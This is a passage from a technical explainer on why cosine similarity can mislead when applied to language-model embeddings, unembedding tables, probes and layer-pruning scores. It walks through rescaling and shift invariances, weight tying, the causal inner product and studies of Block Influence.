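For a question about the capital of Australia, cosine similarity could rank "Canberra" and "Sydney" by angle alone. Ignoring vector length could help if "Sydney" has a longer vector only because the word is more common. But the model's prediction does depend on length. If "Canberra" has the higher cosine and "Sydney" has the higher dot product, the model is more likely to answer "Sydney". The cosine would then show at most that the activation contained a clue to the right answer.

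Cosines also need rescaling before they can produce useful probabilities. They lie between −1 and 1, so a softmax over unscaled cosines can make one token at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely as another. Even if one of 50,000 tokens had a cosine of 1 and all the others −1, its probability would be only about 0.015 percent. Multiplying every cosine by a large positive constant solves this without changing how the tokens rank.

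### A token's two vectors

Some language models store one vector for reading "moon" and another for scoring it as a possible next token. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) found that these two vectors are largely at right angles in several such models, even though they stand for the same word. Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine between them of 0.012 in one version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B.

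The two tables of vectors can be related even though these cosines are near zero. Lopardo and colleagues looked for a single transformation to bring each token's input vector as close as possible to its unembedding vector. The best rotation raised the average cosine to 0.440 in OLMo-1B and 0.456 in Pythia-2.8B. A general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, raised it to 0.574 and 0.518. A linear map fitted to random vectors would reach only about 0.23 for tables of Pythia's size, although a component shared by all the vectors could raise that figure.

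So the input embedding and unembedding tables share some structure that direct cosine similarity doesn't detect. Comparing the input-token vectors of a prompt with the unembedding vectors of a response would give cosine similarities near zero even if the response repeated the prompt word for word.

### Weight tying

When a model uses the same table for input and output embeddings, each token's two embeddings are identical, so their cosine similarity is exactly 1. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (Press and Wolf, 2016) recommended this design, known as weight tying. It improved the predictions of the recurrent networks then in use and could reduce the size of translation models by more than half without harming their performance.

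Tying the input and output embedding tables saves the largest share of parameters in small models. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that the two tables hold 73 percent of the parameters in Pythia-70M but only 9 percent in Pythia-2.8B. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families tie their tables, while DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 keep them separate. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied tables, and those with 8 billion or more have separate ones.

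The cosine between a token's input and output vectors can therefore be 1 or about 0 depending on whether the model ties them, meaning it stores one vector for both uses. Tying also affects the logit lens. Before the first layer, the running vector is the input-token vector x, so in a tied model the token just read gets a score of x · x = ‖x‖², leaving aside the rescaling. This is often the highest score. When it is, the lens returns the last token of the prompt, which is not evidence of what the model will predict.

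A tied table is used for both input and output, but it resembles a separate unembedding table more than a separate input embedding table. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After the best linear mapping, the tied vectors had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied model's unembedding vectors and 0.525 with its input-token vectors. The two versions were trained on somewhat different data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, with Pythia-2.8B, which is untied, gave a similar result.

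The likely cause is an imbalance in training, since about 70 percent of the signal that changed the tied table during the first 1,000 steps came from its use at the output. To test this explanation, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the signal from the input side by five. After 10,000 steps, the similarity to separate input-token vectors had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and the similarity to separate unembedding vectors had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the expected direction but small, and they come from one training run per setting.

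### What each table learns from the text

Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, explain the difference between the tables by the text statistics that shape them. Let e(s) be the input-token vector of a token s, and g(s) its unembedding vector. Yao and Xu derive how training changes these vectors. Leaving out smaller terms and a factor for how often s occurs, the changes are

change in e(s) ≈ Σ P(t comes right after s) × g(t)

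change in g(s) ≈ Σ P(t comes right before s) × e(t)

with each sum running over all tokens t. Training thus moves the input-token vector of s toward the unembedding vectors of the tokens that follow it. It moves the unembedding vector of s toward the input-token vectors of the tokens that precede it. This may be why a token's own two vectors have so little in common, since few tokens regularly follow themselves.

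Two input-token vectors should be similar if the same tokens tend to follow both, and two unembedding vectors if the same tokens tend to precede both. English has pairs of words for which these predictions differ:

| Pair | Tokens before | Tokens after | More similar vectors expected in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "am" and "are" | Different ("I"; "you", "they") | Much the same ("not", "going") | The input table |
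| "a" and "an" | Much the same ("is", "was") | Different ("dog"; "apple") | The unembedding table |

"Hot" and "cold" often have the same tokens before and after them. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a low cosine similarity between their vectors in either embedding table, even though the words have opposite meanings.

Yao and Xu first tested the theory on small networks that learned to add numbers. They controlled how the tokens for 11 to 20 differed in the training data. When the tokens differed only in the answers they led to, the cosines between their input vectors soon reflected numerical order, with closer numbers having more similar vectors. When the tokens differed only in the other inputs that appeared with them, the same order formed more slowly. In a third task, all ten tokens had identical statistics for both the answers and the accompanying inputs. A simple linear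 network gave their vectors nearly the same direction, despite the tokens' different values, and failed to learn the task. A network with a nonlinear step did develop the order, which Yao and Xu trace to a more detailed statistic that combines inputs and answers.

They then trained 12-layer language models with the Qwen2.5 design on five parts of the Pile, a large text collection. Tokens with more similar input vectors tended to have more similar next-token statistics, and tokens with more similar unembedding vectors tended to have more similar previous-token statistics. For input vectors, the agreement was strongest among the most similar tokens. In the mathematical texts, for example, "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" often appear as denominators, usually before "*" or ")", and their input vectors had high cosine similarities with one another. The token "/e", which doesn't occur in those texts,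 was the exception. Models with the Llama 2 design gave similar results.

The evidence from language models is weaker than the evidence from addition because it is correlational and the derivation leaves out attention. It also covers only comparisons within one table.

In a tied model, both kinds of change act on the same vector, so Yao and Xu add the two statistics. They computed this sum from their parts of the Pile and compared it with the published table of Qwen2.5-3B, which is tied. The sum reproduced the main groups of similar tokens and the numerical order of the digits 0 to 9. They warn that such estimates may fail for other models, because the result also depends on a model's random starting values and its actual training data.

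## Models with identical predictions and different cosine similarities

Editing a language model's unembedding table can change the cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors from 0.8 to −1 without changing the probability of any token in any context. The cosine similarity alone therefore can't show whether the model treats the two tokens as similar or as opposites.

Two kinds of edit can change a model's cosine similarities without changing its predictions. One stretches the vectors on one side of a dot product along some directions and shrinks those on the other side along the same directions by the same factor. The other adds the same vector to every unembedding vector.

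### Stretching the vectors

Steck and colleagues proved their result about stretching for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like. The data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item. An entry might be 1 if the user watched a film and 0 otherwise. The model approximates this table by

X ≈ XABᵀ

A and B are tables with one row of k numbers for each item. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user has watched, which is the user's row of XA. An item's embedding is its row of B. The model's score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings, just as a language model's score for a token is the dot product of the context vector and the token's unembedding vector.

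Suppose two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the embedding (2, 1). Now multiply the first entry of every item by 3 and divide the first entry of every user by 3:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First item | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Second item | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| User | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1) |
| User's scores for the items | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Cosine between the items | 0 | 0.8 |

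The new cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Stretching by a factor of t gives a cosine of (t² − 1)/(t² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1. With t = 1/3, the items have a cosine of −0.8, and the user's scores are still 3 and 1.

In general, the stretch is a diagonal matrix D, which multiplies each entry of a vector by its own nonzero number. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹ leaves every score unchanged because

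(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

Whether training settles on one D depends on regularization, a penalty on large numbers that discourages a model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. In both cases, training minimizes the prediction error plus the penalty:

- product penalty: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
- separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the product penalty, A and B appear only as the product ABᵀ, so every D gives an equally good solution.

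Penalizing the user and item embeddings separately rules out this rescaling. Suppose a user and an item each have the single number 1 as their embedding. Tripling the item's number and dividing the user's by 3 keeps their product at 1, so the product penalty doesn't change. But the separate penalties, which square each number, rise from a total of 1 + 1 = 2 to 1/9 + 9, or about 9.1, so training would reverse the rescaling. The only remaining change that leaves the predictions and penalties the same is rotating all the vectors together, which doesn't affect cosines.

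Separate penalties make the cosines unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. They cite experiments in which the product penalty gave better predictions on new data, so choosing separate penalties to get unique cosines could make the model less accurate.

Some choices of D give absurd results. If k equals the number of items, one choice makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Another makes the cosines between users equal to the cosines between their rows in the raw data, so the learned embeddings add nothing to the comparison.

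Steck and colleagues then simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items to test shorter embeddings of 50 numbers. They assigned the items to five clusters and gave each user preferences among the clusters, so they knew which items ought to be similar. After training with the product penalty, they computed the cosines between items under three choices of D, avoiding extreme ones. The three plots look very different, although all three versions give the same scores. A model trained with separate penalties produced another pattern. The simulation illustrates the proof, but it doesn't show how much harm a typical choice of D does, because Steck and colleagues don't measure how well each version recovered the clusters.

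### Comparing an input with an output

Stretching affects a comparison between two items more directly than one between a user and an item. If u is a user's embedding, b and c are two items' embeddings, and dⱼ is the number by which D multiplies entry j, the dot products after the stretch are

user and item: Σ (uⱼdⱼ)(bⱼ/dⱼ) = Σ uⱼbⱼ

item and item: Σ (bⱼ/dⱼ)(cⱼ/dⱼ) = Σ bⱼcⱼ/dⱼ²

D cancels out of the user–item product, so it can affect the user–item cosine only through the vector lengths that divide the product. The sign of this cosine is therefore fixed, whereas the cosine between two items can change from positive to negative.

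The lengths can still change which item appears closest to a user. In the next example, the stretch multiplies the second entry of every item by 3:

| | Score | Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (2, 1) and item (1, 1) | 3 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| User (2, 1) and item (1, 0) | 2 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The model gives the item (1, 1) the higher score in both versions, but after the stretch the other item has the higher cosine. This can't happen if all the item vectors have the same length, because then the cosines rank the items in the same order as the scores.

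The same algebra applies to context vectors and unembedding vectors. Any reversible linear map can be applied to one set, even a map that skews the space, provided that the matching inverse map is applied to the other set. A real language model must also be able to produce the changed context vectors. Many models can do this when the map only stretches individual entries, because the rescaling before the last step multiplies each entry by a learned number. Dividing one of those numbers by 3 and tripling the same entry in every unembedding vector leaves all the scores unchanged. A model that also uses its unembedding table to read tokens would first need a separate copy of the table for output.

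### Shifting every unembedding vector

The softmax allows a further edit that a recommender's raw scores don't. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proved that adding one vector to all the unembedding vectors can bring the cosine between any two of them to −1 or 1 without affecting the probabilities. If f is the context vector, g(y) is the unembedding vector of token y and v is the added vector, the shift multiplies every term of the softmax formula by the same factor, which cancels:

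exp(f · (g(y) + v)) = exp(f · g(y)) × exp(f · v)

Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the context vector is (2, 0). The tokens' original scores are 2 and 1. If these are the only tokens, their probabilities are 73 and 27 percent.

| Vector added | First token | Second token | Cosine | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 | 2 and 1 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 1 and 0 |
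| (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| (−1.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 and −2 |

The scores always differ by 1, so the probabilities stay at 73 and 27 percent.

Adding the same vector to any two different vectors g₁ and g₂ can make their cosine −1 or 1. Subtracting their midpoint leaves two vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Adding g₂ − 2g₁ to the original vectors instead gives g₂ − g₁ and 2(g₂ − g₁), which point in the same direction and have a cosine of 1. Shifting both vectors is equivalent to moving the origin, and the cosine depends on the angle between the two points measured from the origin.

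As Trager and colleagues noted, adding the same vector to every token vector also changes the cosine between a context and a token. It can reverse the sign. For example, adding (−1.5, 0) lowers the cosine between the context (2, 0) and the first token from 0.89 to −0.71. Adding a vector u to every context vector, however, would generally change the predictions, because it would raise each token's score by u · g(y), which generally differs from token to token.

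| Cosine between | Effect of a stretch | Effect of shifting the unembedding vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Two unembedding vectors | Can change it | Can change it |
| A context vector and an unembedding vector | Can change its size but not its sign | Can change it |
| Two context vectors | Can change it | None |
| Two differences between unembedding vectors | Can change it | None |

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two edits and notes that a model's probabilities stay the same under any reversible linear map and any shift.

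### Why centering is not enough

A shift moves the average of all unembedding vectors by the same amount as the vectors themselves. Subtracting that average from each vector, known as centering, therefore gives all shifted versions of a model the same cosines. Theorists often center the vectors by convention, as in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), which concerns whether similar predictions imply similar representations.

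Centering picks one of the equivalent versions, but the cosines in that version don't have to match the model's behavior. In a vocabulary of two tokens, centering gives a cosine of −1 whatever the tokens are. Nielsen also points out that two tokens with a low cosine can both be likely after the same input, even when all vectors have the same length.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens whose vectors average to zero and all have length 1. A yes-or-no question produces the context vector (10, 0):

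| Token | Unembedding vector | Cosine with "yes" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 50% |
| no | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | 50% |
| red | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.0003% |
| blue | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | 0.0003% |

"No" is as likely as "yes", even though the cosine between them is negative. "Red" has a higher cosine with "yes" but almost no probability. If the context vector were (0, 10), "yes" and "red" would share the probability instead. The cosine between two unembedding vectors contains no information about which context vectors the model forms, so it doesn't show which tokens are likely together.

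### What the cosines can reveal

In a workshop paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Nielsen and Grivas show that cosines between output vectors can support definite conclusions about a different kind of model, the sigmoid classifier. A sigmoid classifier decides on each label separately, so it can tag a photo with both "dog" and "beach". It converts each score into a probability without dividing by a sum over the other labels, and it counts a label as present if its score is above zero. Shifting the label vectors would change the predictions, because there is no shared sum to cancel the added amount.

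For such a classifier, the cosines between all pairs of label vectors determine which combinations of labels are possible. Two labels with a cosine of −1 can never be present together, because their scores have opposite signs. Three labels also can't all be present together if their vectors have length 1 and each pair has a cosine of −0.5. The three vectors then add up to zero, so their scores add up to zero for every input and can't all be positive.

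We can infer which combinations of labels are possible from the cosines between the label vectors, but not the reverse. For example, the label vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, while (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, but both pairs allow all four combinations of present and absent.

A softmax classifier ranks the labels instead, and here the cosines between label vectors aren't sufficient. Consider two models with three tokens each:

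| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second token | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Third token | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

All the cosines between tokens are the same in both models. In Model 1, the context (1, 1) gives scores of 1, 1 and 2, so the third token scores highest. In Model 2, the third token's score is always the average of the other two, so it can tie for the highest score but never have the highest score alone.

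According to Nielsen and Grivas, you need the cosines between all differences of unembedding vectors to know which rankings are possible. Token y outranks token z when f · (g(y) − g(z)) is positive. In Model 1, subtracting the first and second tokens' vectors from the third's gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), which have a cosine of 0. In Model 2, it gives (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which have a cosine of −1. The third token in Model 2 can therefore outrank one of the other two only if it ranks below the other.

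Similarly, in a model with a large vocabulary, a token that the model can never rank first could still have ordinary cosine similarities with its neighbors. Grivas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Unargmaxable Outputs in Bottlenecked Neural Networks*, studied models that choose among far more outputs than their vectors have dimensions, as language models do with hundreds of thousands of tokens. In theory, this can make it impossible for the model to rank some outputs first.

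Knowing all the possible rankings is not enough to determine their probabilities or which of them occur on real text. A researcher can test whether a model uses two tokens in the same contexts by recording both tokens' probabilities over many contexts.

### Changing the coordinates of a hidden layer

The freedom to stretch also exists inside a network, wherever one layer passes a vector to the next through a table of weights. If h is an activation and W contains the next layer's weights, then

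(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

for any reversible matrix D. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain tested how much such changes affect cosines in practice, using a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. The edited network made the same prediction for every test image, but the cosines between activations changed by 0.13 on average.

The edit also changed which images appeared most similar. Cain compared each image's ten nearest neighbors before and after the edit, dividing the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.72. This corresponds to roughly 8.4 of the ten neighbors staying the same, so about 16 percent changed, not the roughly 28 percent Cain reports.

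Stronger stretches had a larger effect. In a network that classifies color photos, Cain used a stretch whose largest factor was 20 times its smallest. The nearest neighbor changed for about 37 percent of the images, while the predictions again stayed the same. As expected, a rotation changed neither the nearest neighbors nor the predictions.

These experiments show that networks with identical predictions can have different neighbors, but Cain chose the distortions and the networks were small. Cain notes that normalization and the residual stream may limit which distortions leave a transformer's predictions unchanged. One reason is that a transformer's layers usually rescale the running vector according to its length before using it. A stretch changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors, so after this rescaling, adjusting the next table of weights generally can't undo the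 stretch.

Cain suggests whitening the activations before comparing equivalent networks. If D stretches the activations, their covariance matrix changes to match, so whitening cancels the stretch. The resulting cosines are the same for every equivalent network, but Ren and colleagues' tests of whitening showed that they don't necessarily reflect meaning any better.

### What training can settle

The proofs show that a model's predictions don't determine its cosines, but not that cosines in trained models are random. Training starts from small random numbers and changes them step by step, which can favor some solutions over others that predict equally well. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues) attributes models' tendency to represent concepts as directions partly to this bias in the training method.

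The link Yao and Xu found between cosines and text statistics is also evidence of a regular pattern, so a cosine can be a useful clue to how a model learned its vectors. Evidence for this has to come from experiments on trained models, because the predictions alone are compatible with almost any other cosine.

To get more meaningful cosines, Steck and colleagues suggest training the model on cosine similarity from the start, or correcting for the popularity of items before or during training. They also suggest comparing the model's predictions instead of its embeddings. A user's row of XABᵀ lists the predicted scores for all the items, and D cancels out of this product.

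To compare two contexts in a similar way, one can list the model's scores for all tokens after each context, subtract each list's average, and compute the cosine between the lists. Stretching leaves the scores unchanged, and subtracting the average removes the effect of a shift. The result is therefore the same for all the equivalent models described here, although it measures similarity in predictions, not in meaning.

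### Normalizing during or after training

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the proof by Steck and colleagues but attributes the problem to training embeddings on dot products and then comparing them by cosine. Bouhsine proposes normalizing the embeddings, which means scaling each one to length 1. According to the abstract, normalizing "during or after training with an appropriate objective" removes the freedom to stretch them.

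Normalizing embeddings after training on unrestricted dot products doesn't remove the difference in cosine similarity between equivalent models, because cosine similarity already divides by the vectors' lengths. The items (3, 1) and (3, −1) become about (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32), but their cosine is still 0.8, while the equivalent items (1, 1) and (1, −1) still have a cosine of 0. Bouhsine likewise advises users of such models not to apply cosine similarity without retraining.

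Normalizing during training does work, with a small exception. When all vectors have length 1, the cosine between a user and an item equals the model's score, so no stretch that preserves the scores can change it. The cosine between two items is less secure. Suppose there are two users and two items:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Items | (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) | (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5) |
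| Users | (0.866, 0.5) and (0.866, −0.5) | (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) |
| Cosine between the items | 0 | 0.5 |

The stretch multiplies the items' first entries by 1.225 and their second entries by 0.707, and divides the users' entries by the same numbers. Every vector still has length 1 and every score stays the same, but the cosine between the items changes. Bouhsine's claim that the ambiguity disappears entirely is therefore too strong. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this stretch, because that item's length would grow to 1.225. The exception should rarely matter when there are many items pointing in varied directions.

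PulseAugur, a site that publishes AI-generated summaries of papers, reports that Bouhsine has withdrawn the paper but gives no reason. The withdrawal doesn't affect the case for normalizing during training, because Steck and colleagues had already recommended it and readers can check the argument directly.

Draganov and colleagues prove in *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* that training on cosine similarity makes vectors grow longer, and that the training signal weakens as they do. Moving a vector along its own direction doesn't change its cosines, so each training step moves it at a right angle to that direction. A step of 0.1 lengthens a vector of length 1 to √1.01, and a step of a given size turns a longer vector less. The signal also vanishes when two vectors point in opposite directions. They found that a simple change to the network's starting values speeds up training.

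The rescaling problem is much less serious for text-embedding models than for the unembedding vectors of a language model, because developers often train the former on normalized vectors.

### The causal inner product

Another approach is to keep the trained model and choose a better way to measure angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) use it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* to give a precise meaning to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, one version might treat two representations as the same only if they differ by a rotation, while another also allows stretches.

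Park and colleagues start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen". The difference between their unembedding vectors gives a direction for gender. Similarly, "king" and the French "roi" give a direction for language. Gender and language are causally separable, meaning either can change without the other, as in the four words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Park and colleagues define the causal inner product as a generalized dot product that makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

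They also give a concrete formula, which *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates. For two directions a and b between unembedding vectors, it is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. This gives the same result as whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product.

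Suppose two equivalent models have a vocabulary of only these four words:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| queen | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| roi | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| reine | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| Gender direction (queen − king) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Language direction (roi − king) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Ordinary cosine of the directions | 0 | 0.71 |
| Causal inner product | 0 | 0 |

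Model 2 is Model 1 with the second entry of each unembedding vector added to its first. The context vectors change to match, so both models make the same predictions. Ordinary cosine similarity makes gender and language look related in Model 2 but not in Model 1. Their causal inner product is 0 in both models, because Σ changes along with the vectors. Shifting all the unembedding vectors by the same amount wouldn't matter either, because the shift cancels when one vector is subtracted from another.

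The formula also connects the model's output side to its input side. Suppose we want to change a context vector in Model 2 so that feminine words become more likely without favoring French. Adding the gender direction (−2, −2) would raise the score of "roi" relative to "king" by 4, because its dot product with the language direction is 4. Multiplying the gender direction by Σ⁻¹ gives (0, −2). Adding this vector instead raises "queen" relative to "king" by 4 and doesn't change "roi" relative to "king".

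*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes this connection as a central theoretical contribution of the work. The connection unites three ideas of what a concept's direction is: the shared direction of the differences between word pairs, the direction a linear probe uses to detect the concept, and the direction one adds to an activation to change it.

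In the toy example, the formula makes the gender and language directions orthogonal because the vocabulary contains every combination of the two equally often. In a real vocabulary, two separable concepts may be correlated, for instance if one language has more gendered words than another. Σ would then include that correlation, and the formula might not make their directions exactly orthogonal.

Park and colleagues tested the geometry on Llama-2-7B. Lee and colleagues report that Park's team found linear directions for concepts such as gender, translation, plurals and capital cities, but not for the part-whole relation. The directions of causally separable concepts were orthogonal.

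This orthogonality is weaker evidence than it seems, because Llama-2-7B's vectors have 4,096 entries and random directions in that many dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues obtained similar results from random directions. They argue in a forum version of the critique that the orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere", including where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues add that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even without causal separability.

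Despite the criticism, the causal inner product still gives equivalent models the same angles, and researchers can still use an intervention to test whether a direction changes only the intended concept. But an angle of about 90 degrees doesn't confirm that two concepts are separable if unrelated directions produce the same angle. The theory also covers only the last layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against using it to justify claims about earlier layers.

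A geometry is more convincing if it predicts something that researchers can measure separately. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, study such a case for probes. If two linear probes have the weights w₁ and w₂, and Σ is now the covariance matrix of the activations in a test set, their similarity is

w₁ᵀ Σ w₂ / √(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁ × w₂ᵀ Σ w₂)

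The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes is the correlation between their outputs on the test set. Changing the coordinates of the activations doesn't affect it if the probes are adjusted to give the same outputs. Probes with the weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.71. If the second entry is the same in every activation in the test set, the probes rank all the examples identically and their Mahalanobis cosine is 1.

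Ying and others trained a reference probe on a new kind of data and measured how similar other probes were to it. This similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in the other probes' AUC on the new data. Ying and colleagues later extended the finding to more models, layers and concepts, and proved it for the case where both classes are equally common and the probe outputs are normally distributed. Training the reference probe requires labeled examples of the new data, and the similarity between two probes can change with the test set.

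## What layers and neurons read and write

Each layer of a transformer adds to the running vector at each position. The layer's input and output are therefore two states of the same vector, and the cosine between them shows how far the layer turned it. This cosine is easier to interpret than the one between a context vector and a token, although changing the coordinates of the hidden layers could still change its value. Researchers use it to judge how much a layer matters. For single neurons, they compare the directions a neuron responds to with the direction it adds.

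### Two scores for layers

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, introduced a score called Block Influence. If hₙ₋₁ is the running vector before layer n and hₙ the one after it, then

Block Influence of layer n = 1 − average of cos(hₙ₋₁, hₙ)

with the average taken over all tokens in a sample of text. A layer that never turns the vector scores 0. To make a model smaller, Men and colleagues delete the layers with the lowest scores.

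Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, compare the vectors before and after a block of k consecutive layers, using only the last token of each text. They convert the cosine into an angle:

angular distance = arccos(cos(hₙ, hₙ₊ₖ)) / π

The distance is 0 for the same direction, 0.5 for a right angle and 1 for opposite directions. The method deletes the block with the smallest distance. An optional step called healing then briefly trains the shortened model to repair the damage from the deletion.

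Both methods rely on the running vector being a sum of everything the layers have added. Deleting a layer removes what it added to the sum, which changes the input of every later layer. If that contribution is small compared with the rest of the sum, the later layers receive almost the same input, so one might expect them to produce almost the same output.

### Why the cosine is high by construction

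If a layer adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to a running vector of length 10, the new length is √109, or about 10.44, and

cos = 100 / (10 × 10.44) ≈ 0.96

Block Influence is only 0.04, although everything the layer added is new. Adding a vector of the same length in another direction couldn't have raised the score much, because a vector 0.3 times as long as the running vector can't bring the cosine below √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.954. A low score may therefore mean only that the running vector was already long compared with what the layer added.

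Running vectors do get longer with depth. Most current models rescale the running vector before a layer reads it, but add the layer's result to the original, unscaled vector. Men and colleagues show that in an untrained model of this kind, the length grows roughly with the square root of the number of layers, while each layer's addition stays about the same size. If each addition has length 1 and is at right angles to the sum so far, the cosine for the next layer after n additions is √(n / (n + 1)):

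| Additions so far | Cosine for the next layer | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Every layer in this example adds the same amount of new material, and the score falls only because the total grows. Men and colleagues found similarly high cosine similarities in the deep layers of trained models and concluded that those layers may matter little, but part of that pattern comes from the models' design.

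### What happened when researchers removed layers

In the first results, from 2024, Men and colleagues removed nine of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell only from 45.4 to 44.0 percent. Gromov and colleagues could remove up to about half the layers of Llama-2-70B before its accuracy on question answering collapsed. Those models are now old, and even then there were signs of damage that these scores didn't show.

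The shortened Llama-2-7B scored 0.7 on XSum, a test of writing one-sentence summaries, compared with 19.4 for the full model. In a compressed version of Llama-2-7B, removing nine layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 8 to 41. Its score on MMLU, a test with four answer choices per question, stayed at 43 percent. Choosing among four answers evidently needs less of the model than writing text does.

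Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the deepest layers, except the last one, without computing any similarity. This did much worse than their angular method at first, but nearly as well after a little further training, which they call healing. So the angles helped mainly when the model was not retrained after the deletion.

The score is still used. *Speech Block Influence* (2026) adapts it to models that process speech. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that the score ranks layers for removal better than the paper's own measure does, judged by perplexity.

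### Whether the score predicts the damage

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested the score by removing one layer at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measuring the change in accuracy on ten datasets. Removing layers with higher scores tended to reduce accuracy more, but the correlations were only 0.46 for Pythia, 0.23 for Mistral and 0.15 for OLMo. The score accounts for about 21, 5 and 2 percent of the variation in accuracy loss.

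These figures cover the 28 middle layers of each model. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers because those are easy to recognize as important. Including them would probably have raised the correlations. They also report that the cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases. An exact match among 28 ranks is a strict requirement, but random ranking would be wrong 96.4 percent of the time, so the cosine was only slightly better than chance on this measure.

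The score was furthest off for layer 16 of OLMo. This layer has a low score, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66 percent on average, and to chance level on a set of hard science questions.

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that such a layer can exist however close its score is to zero. Their construction depends on later layers magnifying a small change. In a simplified example, a model answers yes-or-no questions and has the running vector (10, 0, 0). One layer changes the second entry to 0.1 for "yes" or −0.1 for "no". The cosine between its input and output is 0.99995. A later layer multiplies the second entry by 100, and the model answers according to its sign. Without the first layer, the entry stays at 0 and has no sign to determine the answer. Another layer could add 10 to the third entry, which nothing later uses. Its cosine would be 0.71, but removing it would not change any answers.

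Which part of the vector matters also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 reduced OLMo's accuracy by about 41 percent on a set of math problems but by only about 1 percent on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 made Mistral about 25 percent better at the math problems. The cosine scores look much the same on every dataset, which had led an earlier study to conclude that a layer's importance hardly depends on the task.

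As an alternative, Hinostroza and colleagues delete the layer whose removal costs the least accuracy, then test the remaining layers again. They compared this with other methods by removing a quarter of Llama-3-8B and averaging its accuracy on eight benchmarks:

| Basis for choosing layers | Average accuracy | Typical computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 70.0% | |
| Loss of accuracy | 65.0% | 4.6 hours |
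| Cosine | 60.1% | 9 minutes |
| Perplexity | 47.1% | 4.6 hours |

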